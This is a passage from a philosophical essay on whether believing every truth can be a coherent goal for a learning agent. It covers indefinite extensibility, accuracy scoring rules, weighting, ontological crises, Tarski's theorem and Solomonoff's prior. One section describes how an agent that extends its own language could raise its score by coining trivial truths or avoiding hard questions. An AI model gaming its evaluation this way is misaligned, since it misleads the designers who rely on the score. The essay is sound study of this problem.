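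If the norm is a claim about what agents ought to do, we can ask what makes it true. The slogan that belief aims at truth explains in general terms why agents should not believe falsehoods, but not why they should believe every truth. The designer of a learning agent can still impose the second requirement, but it then comes from the designer's choice.

### A direction with no end state

Aristotle described the infinite by saying that "there is always another and another to be taken". His example was dividing a length. Linnebo and Shapiro express his view in two claims: however far we have cut a stick, we can cut any piece again, and we can never have made all the cuts. We can say something similar about the goal of knowing every truth:

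- However many truths the observer knows, there could be a further truth for her to learn.
- She could never reach a state in which no truths remain for her to learn.

The second claim does not follow from the first, as the example of the whole numbers shows. For truths, the extension function and the assumption that what the agent knows always forms a set together support the second claim.

Linnebo and Shapiro also quote the philosopher Jonathan Lear, who points out that anyone cutting a stick will eventually die. The stick is infinitely divisible because its structure would leave more cuts possible whenever the person stopped, not because the person dies. Similarly, the observer's limited lifespan stops her from learning everything, but a longer life would not give her an end state to reach.

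Requiring only that the agent be able to learn each truth at some stage does not recover an end state if there is any truth *p* that she never learns. In that case, "*p*, and she never learns that *p*" is also true. She could not know this second truth, just as she could not truly believe "it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining". So she is able to learn every truth only if she does learn every truth.

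Hall, in *Indefinite Extensibility and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, finds a comparable difficulty with explanation. The principle of sufficient reason states that every contingent truth has a sufficient reason, and a well-known argument uses it to conclude that there are no contingent truths. Samuel Levey replied that contingent truths are indefinitely extensible, so there is no conjunction of them all to explain. Hall considers a potentialist version, on which every contingent truth could be explained at some stage, and argues that it leads to the same conclusion. The problem arises with truths like "*p*, and nothing explains *p*", because explaining both parts would make the second part false.

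Hall concludes that defenders of Levey's approach need a more constructive logic, whereas potentialists about sets can keep classical logic. A modal treatment that works for ordinals may therefore not work for truths.

### Ranking agents by inclusion

A score needs a list of terms to add up, and a rule does not provide one. But we can sometimes compare two agents without a score. If we assume for now that no agent has false beliefs, we can rank one agent above another when it believes everything the other believes and more.

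An agent that believes *a*, *b* and *c* then ranks above one that believes only *a* and *b*. Neither can be compared with an agent that believes only *a* and *d*, because they both believe *b* but not *d*. If agents can have false beliefs, we can also require that the better agent believe no falsehood that the other avoids. This leaves even more pairs unranked. For example, an agent that believes *a*, *b*, *c* and one falsehood no longer ranks above the agent that believes only *a* and *b*.

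Ranking by inclusion covers a smaller share of pairs as the number of truths grows. Suppose the truths are independent, so that an agent could believe any selection of them. Four truths allow 16 selections, which make 120 pairs, and inclusion ranks 65 of them. With ten truths it ranks about 11 per cent of pairs, and with twenty about 0.6 per cent. It is therefore a poor way to compare agents that have studied different subjects. It still works for comparing an agent with its earlier self, as long as the agent keeps its true beliefs and acquires no false ones.

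When inclusion does not rank two agents, some possible agent usually ranks above both. An agent that believes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* ranks above all three agents in the example. This may fail if the truths depend on what the agents choose. Linnebo gives the example of a sequence whose entries someone chooses freely. The second entry could be 0 or 1, but once someone has chosen one, no continuation of the sequence has the other as its second entry. Likewise, the observer might study air pressure first or humidity first. Each choice would make a different proposition about her true, and she could not be right in believing both.

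### A ranking with no best member

Suppose the observer learns one new truth a day, *a*₁, then *a*₂, then *a*₃, and never forgets any. Inclusion ranks each day above all earlier days. Her objective has a clear meaning and ranks all these options, but there is no best day to stop, because stopping a day later would always be better.

Letting her hold infinitely many beliefs would not fix this in general. Believing every truth in the series would be better than stopping on any day. But those truths form a set, and on a fine-grained view the extension function gives another truth outside it. She would do better by believing that one too.

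This is a practical problem only if she has to stop. If she can go on learning forever, she can keep going and be better off each day than the day before. But suppose her discoveries are useful only after she stops and writes a report. If she always waits another day because that would improve the report, she will never write it.

If each day of work counted against her, there could be a best time to stop. She would then need to decide how much each truth is worth compared with a day's work, which inclusion does not determine.

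### Everything one agent will ever express

The truths that one agent will ever be able to express are a much smaller collection. Suppose the agent adds finitely many sentences to her language at each step, with one step for every whole number. If she adds three sentences at the first step and five at the second, we can number them 1 to 3 and 4 to 8, and so on. Every sentence she ever adds gets a number, so in standard mathematics her sentences form a countable set. If each sentence has a fixed meaning and is either true or false, the true ones also form a set, *E*.

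Grim's argument does not rule out *E*. The argument requires a truth for every subset of the supposed set of truths, and all those truths must belong to the set. If *E* is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that it has more subsets than there are whole numbers. The observer's language has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers, so it has no sentence about most subsets of *E*. There may be truths about those subsets, but *E* is not meant to contain them.

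She could eventually have a sentence about every finite subset of *E*, because there are only countably many. She could also describe some infinite subsets, such as the truths she first expresses at even-numbered steps. But most infinite subsets follow no pattern she will ever describe.

The objective "believe every truth you will ever be able to express" therefore has a definite set of truths to cover. It can also have a best outcome, even if she never finishes. Suppose she adds two sentences a day and correctly settles one, always taking the oldest. After 100 days she has 200 sentences, half of them unsettled, and the backlog keeps growing. But she settles sentence 150 on day 150, and eventually reaches every other sentence too. If she keeps her true beliefs, she will eventually believe each truth in *E*, although there is no day on which she believes them all.

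The drawback is that *E* depends on what she chooses to express. *E* will include certain truths about air pressure only if she buys a barometer. An agent can make its task easier by no longer adding sentences, and scores that an agent can influence through its choice of language have the same problem. Two agents could each believe everything in their own version of *E* without either ranking above the other by inclusion.

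It is also debatable whether *E* is a definite set from the start. If a fixed program determines which sentences she adds, it settles in advance what she will be able to express. But if she chooses freely and the future is open, nothing yet settles which sentences she will add. Someone who thinks her future is already settled can treat *E* as an ordinary set today. A strict potentialist would say that "every truth she will ever express" still has no complete range, so a claim about all those truths may again need a generic explanation.

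## Scoring beliefs as the number of propositions grows

Ranking agents by inclusion leaves most pairs unranked, which is a good reason to want a score. A score can't cover all truths if they form no set, but the weather observer can still add up the accuracy of her opinions across her current proposition space. When that space grows, she has to compare a total over the larger space with a total over the smaller one, and the result depends on choices that make no difference while the space stays fixed.

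### The quadratic score

Let *c* be the observer's credence in a proposition, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *v* be 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The quadratic score, or Brier score, gives her credence a penalty of

(*v* − *c*)²

A credence of 0.9 in a truth costs 0.01, and the same credence in a falsehood costs 0.81.

Squaring the distance removes an incentive to exaggerate confidence. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident that it will rain. If the penalty were just the distance from the truth, she would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. By pretending to be certain of rain, she could cut that to 0.3. With squares, she expects a penalty of 0.21 at a credence of 0.7 and 0.3 at a credence of 1, so she expects to do best by keeping her credence at 0.7. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a scoring rule with this feature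 "proper".

The observer's score is still a weighted sum of accuracies, but it now has one term for each proposition in her space, true or false. To get accuracies from penalties, we have to decide which credence scores zero. The table gives three options. In each case the observer starts with a credence of 0.9 that it is raining, which is true, and then adds a credence of 0.6 that the pressure is falling. Both propositions have weight 1.

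| Measure | Accuracy | Rain only | With pressure, if it is falling | With pressure, if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −(*v* − *c*)² | −0.01 | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Credit | 1 − (*v* − *c*)² | 0.99 | 1.83 | 1.63 |
| Neutral | 1 − 4(*v* − *c*)² | 0.96 | 1.32 | 0.52 |

For a fixed list of propositions, all three measures rank agents identically because they differ only in scale and in a constant added for each proposition. Each new proposition adds the constant again, so the measures give different results on whether the agent should have formed an opinion about it.

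In *Epistemic Expansions*, Carr works out what each choice implies. Under the penalty measure, having no opinion is as good as being certain of the truth, so the observer would do best to have opinions only where she can't go wrong, such as on whether 2 = 2. Under the credit measure, having no opinion is as bad as being certain of a falsehood, so any new opinion improves her score unless it is as wrong as possible. She gains even by becoming certain both that the pressure is falling and that it isn't. Under the neutral measure, a missing opinion scores the same as a credence of 0.5, so a new opinion can raise or lower her score.

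We could avoid the choice by refusing to compare scores over different spaces. In *Repugnant Accuracy*, Talbot objects that some of these comparisons are easy. He imagines an agent, One, that is certain of a single truth and has no other opinions. An omniscient agent is clearly better off than One, even if we remove the truth that One knows from the omniscient agent's opinions. The example also works with an agent that knows a million truths, so it doesn't require omniscience to be possible. Carr adds that it is sometimes irrational to drop an opinion without new evidence, and that we couldn't explain this if the states before and after were incomparable.

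Carr also considers giving an agent that lacks opinions on some propositions a range of scores, one for each way of filling in the missing opinions. But filling in some of them produces a range inside the original one. If one range counts as better than another only when every score in it is higher than every score in the other, the agent never ranks above or below a version of itself that has filled in some of the missing opinions.

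### Phoebe and Daphne

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew compares two people. Phoebe has very accurate credences in one million propositions. Daphne has credences in those propositions and in 999 million others, but each of her credences is only slightly more accurate than inaccurate. If, for illustration, each of Phoebe's credences has an accuracy of 0.9 and each of Daphne's has an accuracy of 0.001, then on the neutral measure Phoebe has a credence of about 0.84 in each truth and Daphne about 0.5003.

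| | Opinions | Accuracy of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoebe | 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 900,000 | 0.9 |
| Daphne | 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

Daphne has the higher total, but no one would rather ask her than Phoebe about any question on which Phoebe has an opinion.

Pettigrew takes the problem from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. In 1984 Derek Parfit pointed out that if we add up well-being, for any large population of happy people there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The corresponding claim about belief is that for any finite stock of excellent opinions, some much larger stock of barely accurate ones is better. Talbot's example compares certainty about all the wisdom that humanity will ever acquire with a vast number of faint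 hunches, each about whether there is a particle at some arbitrary point in space and time. If we simply add up accuracy, enough hunches will be better than the certainty, which is hard to accept.

According to Talbot, Pettigrew accepts this conclusion because he thinks every way of avoiding it has equally implausible consequences. The obvious alternative is to average the scores, which puts Phoebe far ahead. But then One, which is certain of a single truth, scores as well as an omniscient agent and better than an agent that is almost certain of a billion truths.

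Averaging penalties also discourages curiosity. Suppose the observer has a credence of 0.8 that it is raining and then forms a credence of 0.6 that the pressure is falling. If both are true, her penalties are 0.04 and 0.16. Her average penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.10, although she now leans the right way on two questions instead of one. By her own credences, she expects a penalty of 0.16 on the rain and 0.24 on the pressure, so she would improve her expected average if she could forget about the pressure. By the same reasoning, she should then forget about the rain and keep only opinions of which she is certain.

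A critical-level rule counts an opinion in an agent's favour only if its accuracy is above some threshold. If the threshold is high enough, all of Daphne's opinions count against her. Talbot tries a threshold of 0.96, which is the accuracy of a credence of 0.9 in a truth on the neutral measure. A credence of 0.89 in a truth has an accuracy of 0.9516, so it lowers the agent's total by 0.0084. Certainty in a falsehood has an accuracy of −3 and lowers the total by 3.96. Adding credences of 0.89 in 472 truths would therefore be worse than adding certainty in one falsehood. Lowering the threshold makes such cases less extreme, but it also counts opinions closer to Daphne's in the agent's favour.

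Another approach gives each opinion less value as the total number of opinions grows. For example, we could divide the total accuracy by the number of opinions plus 100. With many opinions, this is close to an average, so adding hunches eventually stops raising the score. An agent with 100 perfect opinions scores 100/200 = 0.5. If it adds 300 opinions with an accuracy of 0.1 each, its score falls to 130/500 = 0.26. If it instead becomes certain of one falsehood, with an accuracy of −3, its score falls only to 97/201, or about 0.48. Being certain of a falsehood would therefore do less harm than adding 300 slightly accurate opinions. Talbot describes the general problem, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved arises for populations.

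Someone who can't decide between these rules might weigh each by how plausible it seems. Greaves and Ord find in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that when the number of lives at stake is large, this policy leads to the same choices as the total and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks those views improbable. Much the same should happen with opinions. On the neutral measure, two averages can differ by at most 4, but two totals can differ by any amount. Once we fix an exchange rate between the rules, the total will determine the choice whenever there are enough propositions, even if we think it only 1 per cent likely to be the right rule. Weighing the rules by plausibility can therefore still lead us to prefer Daphne.

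Pettigrew limits this problem by distinguishing the value of a state of belief from its rationality. Daphne may be better off than Phoebe, but he judges whether Phoebe's credences are rational by comparing them only with other credences in the same million propositions. Talbot points out that in ethics, too, we can rank outcomes that nobody could bring about, but we judge people by the options they had. This distinction is a reasonable way to protect the standard arguments about rational credence. It is less useful for an agent that can choose which concepts to acquire, because its options then include larger and smaller sets of propositions.

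### Trivial truths and weights

So far, every proposition has had the same weight. This is implausible, because some truths seem hardly worth knowing. Talbot's examples are the number of dust motes on his desk and the phone number a stranger's grandparents had in 1972. He thinks that weighting propositions by how interesting they are solves the problem of the hunches about particles. If accurate opinions on boring topics are worth nothing, any number of them is still worth nothing. Alternatively, each could have infinitesimal value, meaning a value greater than zero but so small that no finite number of them would be worth as much as one accurate opinion on an interesting topic.

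This reply isn't available in ethics, where few people would say that uninteresting lives don't count. Talbot therefore thinks that Pettigrew conceded too soon. But if the barely accurate opinions are all on interesting topics, the repugnant comparison returns. Talbot suggests that there may be too few interesting propositions for this to happen, or that the conclusion is tolerable when restricted to them. The restricted conclusion does seem less bad, since barely accurate opinions on a trillion deep questions might be worth a great deal.

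Talbot says that boring truths can't have more than infinitesimal value, or else enough of them would outweigh all human wisdom. That holds if they have equal weights. We could instead list the locations of particles and give the truth about the particle at the first location a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. The total weight would then never exceed 1, however long the list got. But equally boring truths would have different weights only because of their places on the list.

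Weights don't change how probable a proposition must be before believing it has positive expected value, provided that they stay the same however the world turns out. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *R* and *W* scoring for plain belief, believing something with a probability of *p* has an expected value of *pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*). If a belief about fundamental physics earns 10 when true and loses 20 when false, and one about blades of grass earns 1 or loses 2, the threshold is 2/3 for both. The heavier weight does give the agent a reason to spend more time on physics.

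Matters change if a proposition's weight depends on the facts. Talbot shows this with two propositions, *A* and *B*, where *B* follows from *A*. Let *A* be "there is a storm at sea" and *B* be "there is a storm at sea or on land". An agent with a credence of 0.7 in *A* and 0.4 in *B* is incoherent, because *B* can't be less likely than *A*. With equal weights, an agent with 0.55 in both has a lower total penalty whatever happens:

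| | Incoherent agent (0.7, 0.4) | Coherent agent (0.55, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| Only *B* true | 0.85 | 0.505 |
| Neither true | 0.65 | 0.605 |

This is the usual accuracy argument for coherence. But if *B* is boring whenever there is a storm at sea, then only *A* counts during a storm, and the incoherent agent's penalty is 0.09 while the coherent agent's is 0.2025. Talbot proves that for some pairs of propositions, no coherent agent beats an incoherent one in every possible situation. He concludes that accuracy can't show that everyone's credences should always be coherent.

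A designer could keep the argument for coherence by fixing positive weights in advance. But what is worth knowing often depends on the facts. The exact air pressure matters more to the observer if a storm is coming, and she may not know whether one is when she assigns the weights.

Any additive score also permits trade-offs. On the neutral measure, becoming certain of a falsehood lowers the score by 3 if the agent previously had no opinion, and becoming certain of four truths raises it by 4. An agent could therefore raise its score by convincing itself of a falsehood, if that somehow led it to the four truths. Berker (2013) argues in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* that nearly everyone finds some such trade-offs unacceptable, and that we therefore shouldn't derive what to believe from what it would be good to believe. This is a serious objection to using a score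 as a theory of justified belief. It has less force against using one to compare agents' final beliefs, since we can say that the agent with four truths and one falsehood ended up better off without saying that it was right to believe the falsehood.

### Infinite proposition spaces

An agent with finitely many concepts may still be able to form infinitely many propositions, such as one about the rainfall on each future day. Park and Jung (2023), in *Infinite Opinion Sets and Relative Accuracy*, argue that infinite sets of opinions produce several bad results for theories based on accuracy, some of them fatal. One difficulty arises when every truth has a weight of 1. An agent with an accuracy of 0.9 on each truth then has an infinite total, and so does an agent with an accuracy of 0.8 on each, so the totals don't distinguish them even though the first agent does better on every question.

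Weighting the propositions can make the total finite. For instance, the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. But this works only for countably many propositions, meaning no more than there are whole numbers.

1. Suppose that every proposition in some collection has a positive weight, and that no finite selection of them has weights adding up to more than *W*.
2. For each whole number *n* from 1 upwards, let group *n* contain the propositions with a weight of at least 1/*n*.
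3. Any *k* propositions in group *n* have weights adding up to at least *k*/*n*. This can't exceed *W*, so *k* is at most *nW*. Every group is therefore finite.
4. Every positive weight is at least 1/*n* for some *n*, so every proposition belongs to some group.
5. We can list the members of group 1, then the new members of group 2, then those of group 3, and so on. Every proposition gets a place in the list, so there are only countably many.

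If the weights sum to 1, for example, at most two propositions can have a weight of 1/2 or more, and at most a hundred can have a weight of 1/100 or more.

Many collections of propositions are too large to list. For example, there is a proposition for each exact value that the air pressure might have, and by Cantor's theorem there are uncountably many of these. If the total weight is finite, all but countably many of them have a weight of zero. The observer could be wrong about every zero-weight proposition with no effect on its score, and two agents who disagreed about all of them could have the same score.

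One could replace the sum with an integral, which gives weight to ranges of pressures instead of exact values. The score would then cover the whole continuum, but no single exact value would affect it, even though the objective is supposed to cover every truth. The truths that an agent will ever express don't have this problem, because they are countable and each can have a positive weight.

A different idea is to score the observer by the proportion of truths that she knows. For a finite list, this is just the number she knows divided by the length of the list. For an infinite list, we can take longer and longer initial stretches and see what the proportion approaches. Suppose the truths are *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and so on, and that she knows all the odd-numbered ones and no others. In the original order, with the truths she knows in bold, the list begins

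**t₁**, t₂, **t₃**, t₄, **t₅**, t₆, …

and the proportion approaches one half. Now list the same truths differently, taking the next odd-numbered one and then the next two even-numbered ones each time:

**t₁**, t₂, t₄, **t₃**, t₆, t₈, **t₅**, t₁₀, t₁₂, …

Every truth still appears exactly once, because the odd and even numbers never run out. But she knows only one truth in each group of three, so the proportion she knows approaches one third, even though she hasn't forgotten anything. We can get any proportion between 0 and 1 by putting more or fewer even-numbered truths between the odd-numbered ones.

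So "half of all truths" has no meaning until we choose an order for the truths. We might list sentences by length, but length depends on the language, and a language with a short word for air pressure would put truths about air pressure earlier in the list. Listing sentences in the order in which the observer comes to express them would be less arbitrary. This order can also mislead, because with her growing backlog she has settled only half of her sentences so far at the end of each day, even though she eventually settles every one.

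### When the agent extends its own language

The barometer example shows how much a new concept can change a score. Suppose that before the barometer arrived, the observer was certain, and right, about all 256 of her propositions. On the neutral measure, her total was 256 and her average was 1. She then learns what air pressure is, but doesn't look at the dial, and has a credence of 0.5 that the pressure is falling.

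She is now certain, and right, about half of her 65,536 propositions, including "it is raining or the pressure is falling", which follows from the rain alone. She has a credence of 0.5 in each of the rest, and so an accuracy of zero on each. One of these is "it is raining and the pressure is falling". Her total accuracy has therefore risen from 256 to 32,768, while her average has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Under the penalty measure, her total has gone from 0 to −8,192. All three scores changed only because she acquired one concept and doesn't know how it applies.

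An agent that can extend its own language can raise its total score by coining easy propositions. On a fine-grained view, "1 = 1", "2 = 2" and "3 = 3" are separate truths, so the agent could collect a point for each of a billion such truths without learning anything about the weather. It can also keep its average high by avoiding hard subjects. Suppose its average accuracy over ten opinions is 0.8, and it expects to score only 0.36 on a new question about pressure. Taking up the question would raise its total from 8 to 8.36 but lower its average to 0.76. Coining easy truths helps the average too, since adding a thousand perfect opinions to the original ten would raise it from 0.8 to about 0.998.

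Carr discusses a similar worry about inventing concepts. You could call your friend Rachel "Srachel" on Tuesdays and wonder whether Srachel, who went to karaoke, is the same person as Rachel, who gave a talk on Wednesday. It would be odd if good reasoning required this. Carr replies that you already had the concept of Rachel on Tuesdays, so the new name may not let you draw any new distinction. Counting distinctions between possibilities, rather than names or sentences, keeps many trivial additions from raising the score. On a coarse-grained view, the agent earns a single point for all its equations. But then mathematical discoveries earn nothing either, and the change doesn't help with the barometer, which brought a real distinction.

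Carr suggests asking whether an opinion does better than chance. We fill in an agent's missing opinions as neutrally as possible, consistently with the opinions she already has, and then score the result over the full space. Learning the concept of air pressure then doesn't change the observer's score, because we would already have filled in a credence of 0.5 for "the pressure is falling", which is the credence she now has. Coining "1 = 1" doesn't raise her score either, because the neutral credence in a logical truth is certainty. She also has no reason to avoid hard questions, since she can always match the neutral credence.

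But there may be no single neutral way to fill in the gaps. If the options are "falling" and "not falling", a neutral credence in "falling" is 1/2. If they are "falling", "steady" and "rising", it is 1/3. Suppose the pressure is falling and the observer's credence in "falling" is 0.4. She has done worse than the neutral credence on the two-way division but better on the three-way one. Carr accepts that the choice depends on the perspective of the theorist doing the scoring. The theorist also needs to have a full space of possibilities in mind. If the agent could always gain new propositions, the theorist has to choose where to stop adding possibilities, and a later theorist with a larger space could give the same agent a different score.

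The approach also doesn't discourage collecting truths that are dull but not logically guaranteed. The observer could still do much better than chance by counting the dust motes on a thousand desks. To discourage that, somebody has to give those truths a low weight. If the agent assigns the weights, it can choose ones that suit it, so it would be better for a designer to assign them. But the designer may lack concepts the agent will later acquire, and then can't weight the new propositions one by one. The alternative is a rule for extending the old credences and weights to the larger space of propositions.

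### Carrying old credences and weights over

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for credences they called "reverse Bayesianism". In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules out some possibilities, and the remaining ones keep their probabilities in the same ratio. Karni and Vierø apply the same idea when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities. The old possibilities lose some probability to the new ones, but their ratios to each other stay the same.

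Suppose the observer gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tonight and 0.4 to a dry night. She then hears about hail, which had never occurred to her, and gives it 0.1. Her probabilities for rain and a dry night fall to 0.54 and 0.36, which are still in the ratio of three to two. The rule doesn't tell her how much probability to give hail, so she needs some other basis for choosing it, and her choice affects her score. If it rains, her penalty for rain is now 0.46² = 0.2116 instead of 0.4² = 0.16, only because she gave some probability to hail.

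Keeping the ratios isn't always reasonable. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that a new possibility can change how well the old ones explain what we have seen. Suppose the observer finds the courtyard wet in the morning and is 90 per cent confident that it rained. Then she learns about garden sprinklers. A sprinkler would explain the wet courtyard without any rain, so she should become less confident that it rained, but she can't if the ratio of rain to no rain has to stay at nine to one.

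A defender could say that her old idea of a night without rain left sprinklers out, so the old possibilities were rain and "no rain, and nothing else to wet the courtyard". If she now gives a probability of 1/3 to a dry night with a sprinkler, rain falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and a dry night without one falls from 0.1 to about 0.07. These two are still in the ratio of nine to one, while the odds of rain against no rain, with or without a sprinkler, are now three to two, which seems sensible. But this reply depends on deciding afterwards which of the new propositions matches her old "it did not rain". Her original sentence doesn't determine which one does, and the rule gives different answers for the two readings.

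We could treat weights in the same way, keeping the ratios between the old ones. Two agents who differ only on old questions would then keep the same ranking after the space grows. But if the total weight has to stay at 1, every new batch of propositions reduces the weight of the old ones. If each batch takes a tenth of the total, the observer's original propositions will have only about half a per cent of the weight after fifty batches. If the original propositions instead keep half the weight permanently, and later batches get a quarter, an eighth and so on, a major discovery in the twentieth batch would count for almost nothing. Neither schedule has much to do with how important the propositions are.

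Keeping ratios also assumes that the old propositions survive. Sometimes a better theory replaces the terms in which an agent's goals were stated. Peter de Blanc discussed this problem for artificial agents in 2011 and called it an "ontological crisis". An agent has a model of the world with a set of possible states, and a utility function that assigns a value to each state. If the agent adopts a new model with different states, the utility function doesn't apply to them.

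De Blanc's method looks for a translation between the two models, based on how their states behave. In outline, it works like this:

1. Match each state of one model with states of the other, in both directions. The match can be a matter of probability, so that a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another.
2. Choose the matches that best preserve behaviour. If an agent translates a state and then works out the effects of an action, it should get roughly the same result as if it had worked out the effects first and translated afterwards.
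3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities.

Suppose an old model of the weather has two states, settled and unsettled, with utilities of 1 and 0. A new model has three states: high, falling and low pressure. If high pressure behaves like settled weather, low pressure like unsettled weather, and falling pressure like an even mixture of the two, high pressure has a utility of 1, low pressure 0 and falling pressure 0.5.

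De Blanc's utilities belong to states of the world, so applying his method to the weights in an accuracy score would extend it, which seems possible in principle. If an old proposition corresponds partly to each of two new ones, we could divide its weight between them. But the method can only pass on weights that the agent already had. If the new model includes propositions with no counterpart in the old one, the agent needs another way to set their weights.

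The method also relies on behaviour to match old states to new ones. Suppose two old states look alike and respond alike to every action, but the agent values only one of them. Swapping their matches would preserve behaviour equally well, so the method gives no reason to attach the value to one new state rather than the other.

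## What a learner with a fixed language cannot represent

A designer could avoid passing weights from one set of concepts to another by giving the agent a single, very expressive language at the start. The agent would never need a new word and would only have to work through more of the sentences it could already write. There would be countably many sentences, so each could have a positive weight, and the true ones would form an ordinary set. But if the language is rich enough, it can't define truth for its own sentences, and a learner that uses it will rule out some hypotheses people take seriously.

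### Tarski's theorem

In 1933 the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent language with negation and ordinary arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Arithmetic matters because we can give every sentence and formula a number, and then statements about numbers can serve as statements about sentences. To define truth, the language would need a formula that applies to a number if and only if that number belongs to a true sentence.

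The proof is another diagonal argument. Number all the formulas that have one blank, *x*, and ask whether each is true of its own number. The list might begin like this:

| Number | Formula | True of its own number? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* is even | no |
| 2 | *x* is greater than 1 | yes |
| 3 | *x* is prime | yes |
| 4 | *x* is odd | no |

The condition "formula number *x* is false of *x*" holds for 1 and 4 but not for 2 and 3, so it differs from each formula at that formula's own number. If the language could define truth, it could also express this condition, which would then be on the list with some number *d*. But the condition would then be true of *d* if and only if it was false of *d*.

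A stronger language can define truth for a weaker one. Set theory, for example, can define truth for arithmetic, but by Tarski's theorem it cannot define truth for its own language. That takes a still stronger language, and logicians call the resulting series of languages the Tarski hierarchy.

Suppose an agent's only language is that of arithmetic. "Believe every true sentence of arithmetic" is a definite goal, and a designer can state it in set theory. The agent can follow it as a schema but can't express it as a single general sentence in its own language. Reserving a word for "true" wouldn't help much. The word could come to mean "true sentence of the original language", but that meaning wouldn't cover the new sentences that contain the word.

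### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s that was meant to leave out as little as possible. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) describes how to calculate it using a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Each minimal program that makes the computer print something beginning with a given string adds 2⁻ˡ to that string's prior, where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits. If there were just two such programs, with 10 and 12 bits, the prior would be 1/1,024 + 1/4,096, or about 0.0012. A string's prior is roughly the chance of getting that string by feeding the computer random bits.

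To predict the next bit, we divide the prior of each continuation by the prior of the string so far. If the string has a prior of 0.0012 and the same string followed by a 1 has a prior of 0.0009, the probability of a 1 is 0.0009/0.0012, or three quarters. A string gets more weight if short programs can produce it, or if many programs can.

The result depends on which universal computer we choose. With a natural choice, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s and then 1s forever". Neth points out that on other computers the second program is shorter, and after ten 0s the corresponding prior may favour a 1 next. The usual defence is that all these priors come to agree as the data accumulate.

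### The device that answers every question

The prior covers every computable way of producing a sequence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that this is still too narrow. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines aliens who sell black boxes that solve the halting problem. The boxes can tell whether any given program will ever finish running, which no ordinary computer can do for all programs. Scientists test a sample box in every way they can think of, and it is always right. But the AI that protects Earth from fraud uses Solomonoff's prior, so it assigns such boxes a probability of zero and attributes the sample's success to luck.

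A prior based on a stronger kind of computer would only move the problem up a level, because that kind has a halting problem of its own. Dai had hoped to avoid the whole series by using descriptions in the language of set theory instead of programs. Tarski's theorem defeats this too:

1. Choose a language *L* that is rich enough for the theorem to apply.
2. Build a prior in which an object's probability comes from its descriptions in *L*. In Dai's version, a description of *l* symbols from an alphabet of *n* symbols contributes *n*⁻ˡ.
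3. An object with no finite description in *L* then has a probability of zero.
4. Imagine a device that correctly answers every yes-or-no question in *L*. A description of it in *L* would give us a definition of truth for *L*, since a sentence is true if and only if the device answers "yes" to it.
5. By Tarski's theorem, *L* has no such definition, so it has no description of the device.
6. The prior therefore gives the device a probability of zero, and ordinary Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero.
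7. A person would think the device very unlikely but not impossible, and might come to believe in it after enough correct answers.

According to Dai, we cannot create a contradiction by asking the device about its own future answers and then doing the opposite, because the device answers only questions in *L*, and describing the universe that contains it requires a richer language. Dai was replying to a commenter on a later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, who worried that such a contradiction would make the device impossible. In *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, Ord and Kieu similarly argue that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function.

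Even with this zero, the prior doesn't rule out anything the scientists could observe, because any finite list of answers has a description in *L*. A learner could discover that, among the programs it has run to the end, those the box said would finish always do. But it couldn't believe that the box is right about all programs.

### Berry's paradox

In Berry's paradox, the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" has fewer than sixty letters, yet it seems to define a number that can't be defined so briefly. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, uses the same idea against any proposed universal prior *P*. Given an extremely small probability that is quick to write down, "the first object to which *P* assigns less than this probability" is a short description of an object *x*. A prior that favours short descriptions should therefore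 assign *x* a reasonable probability, but by the definition of *x*, *P* doesn't.

Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, asked whether the argument depends on favouring short descriptions. Dai answered with a version that requires only that a universal prior "dominate" its rivals. *P* dominates *P*′ if there is some limit to how many times greater the probability from *P*′ can be than the probability from *P*. A simplified version of his construction starts with a *P* that gives 1/2 to the number 1, 1/4 to the number 2, 1/8 to the number 3 and so on. We then define *P*′ by raising the probabilities of a few selected numbers:

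| *n* | First number with *P* below 1/1,000ⁿ | *P* | *P*′ | *P*′ divided by *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/3 | about 340 |
| 2 | 20 | about 1 in a million | 1/9 | about 117,000 |
| 3 | 30 | about 1 in a billion | 1/27 | about 40 million |

The selected numbers receive 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, and the other numbers share the remaining half in their old proportions. The last column grows without limit, so *P* doesn't dominate *P*′. If *P* is definable at some level of the Tarski hierarchy, *P*′ is definable at most one level higher.

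Demski suspected that problems arise when we try to speak of all well-defined priors at once. Dai replied that we would still have an easy way to reject any particular candidate. This method is much like Grim's "logic bomb". Dai also pointed to Shapiro and Wright's work on indefinite extensibility, but wasn't sure it would help.

### What the replies concede

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Dai that Solomonoff's prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, and doesn't assume that the universe is computable. A person's thinking about uncomputable boxes is presumably computable, so the prior already includes the resulting predictions.

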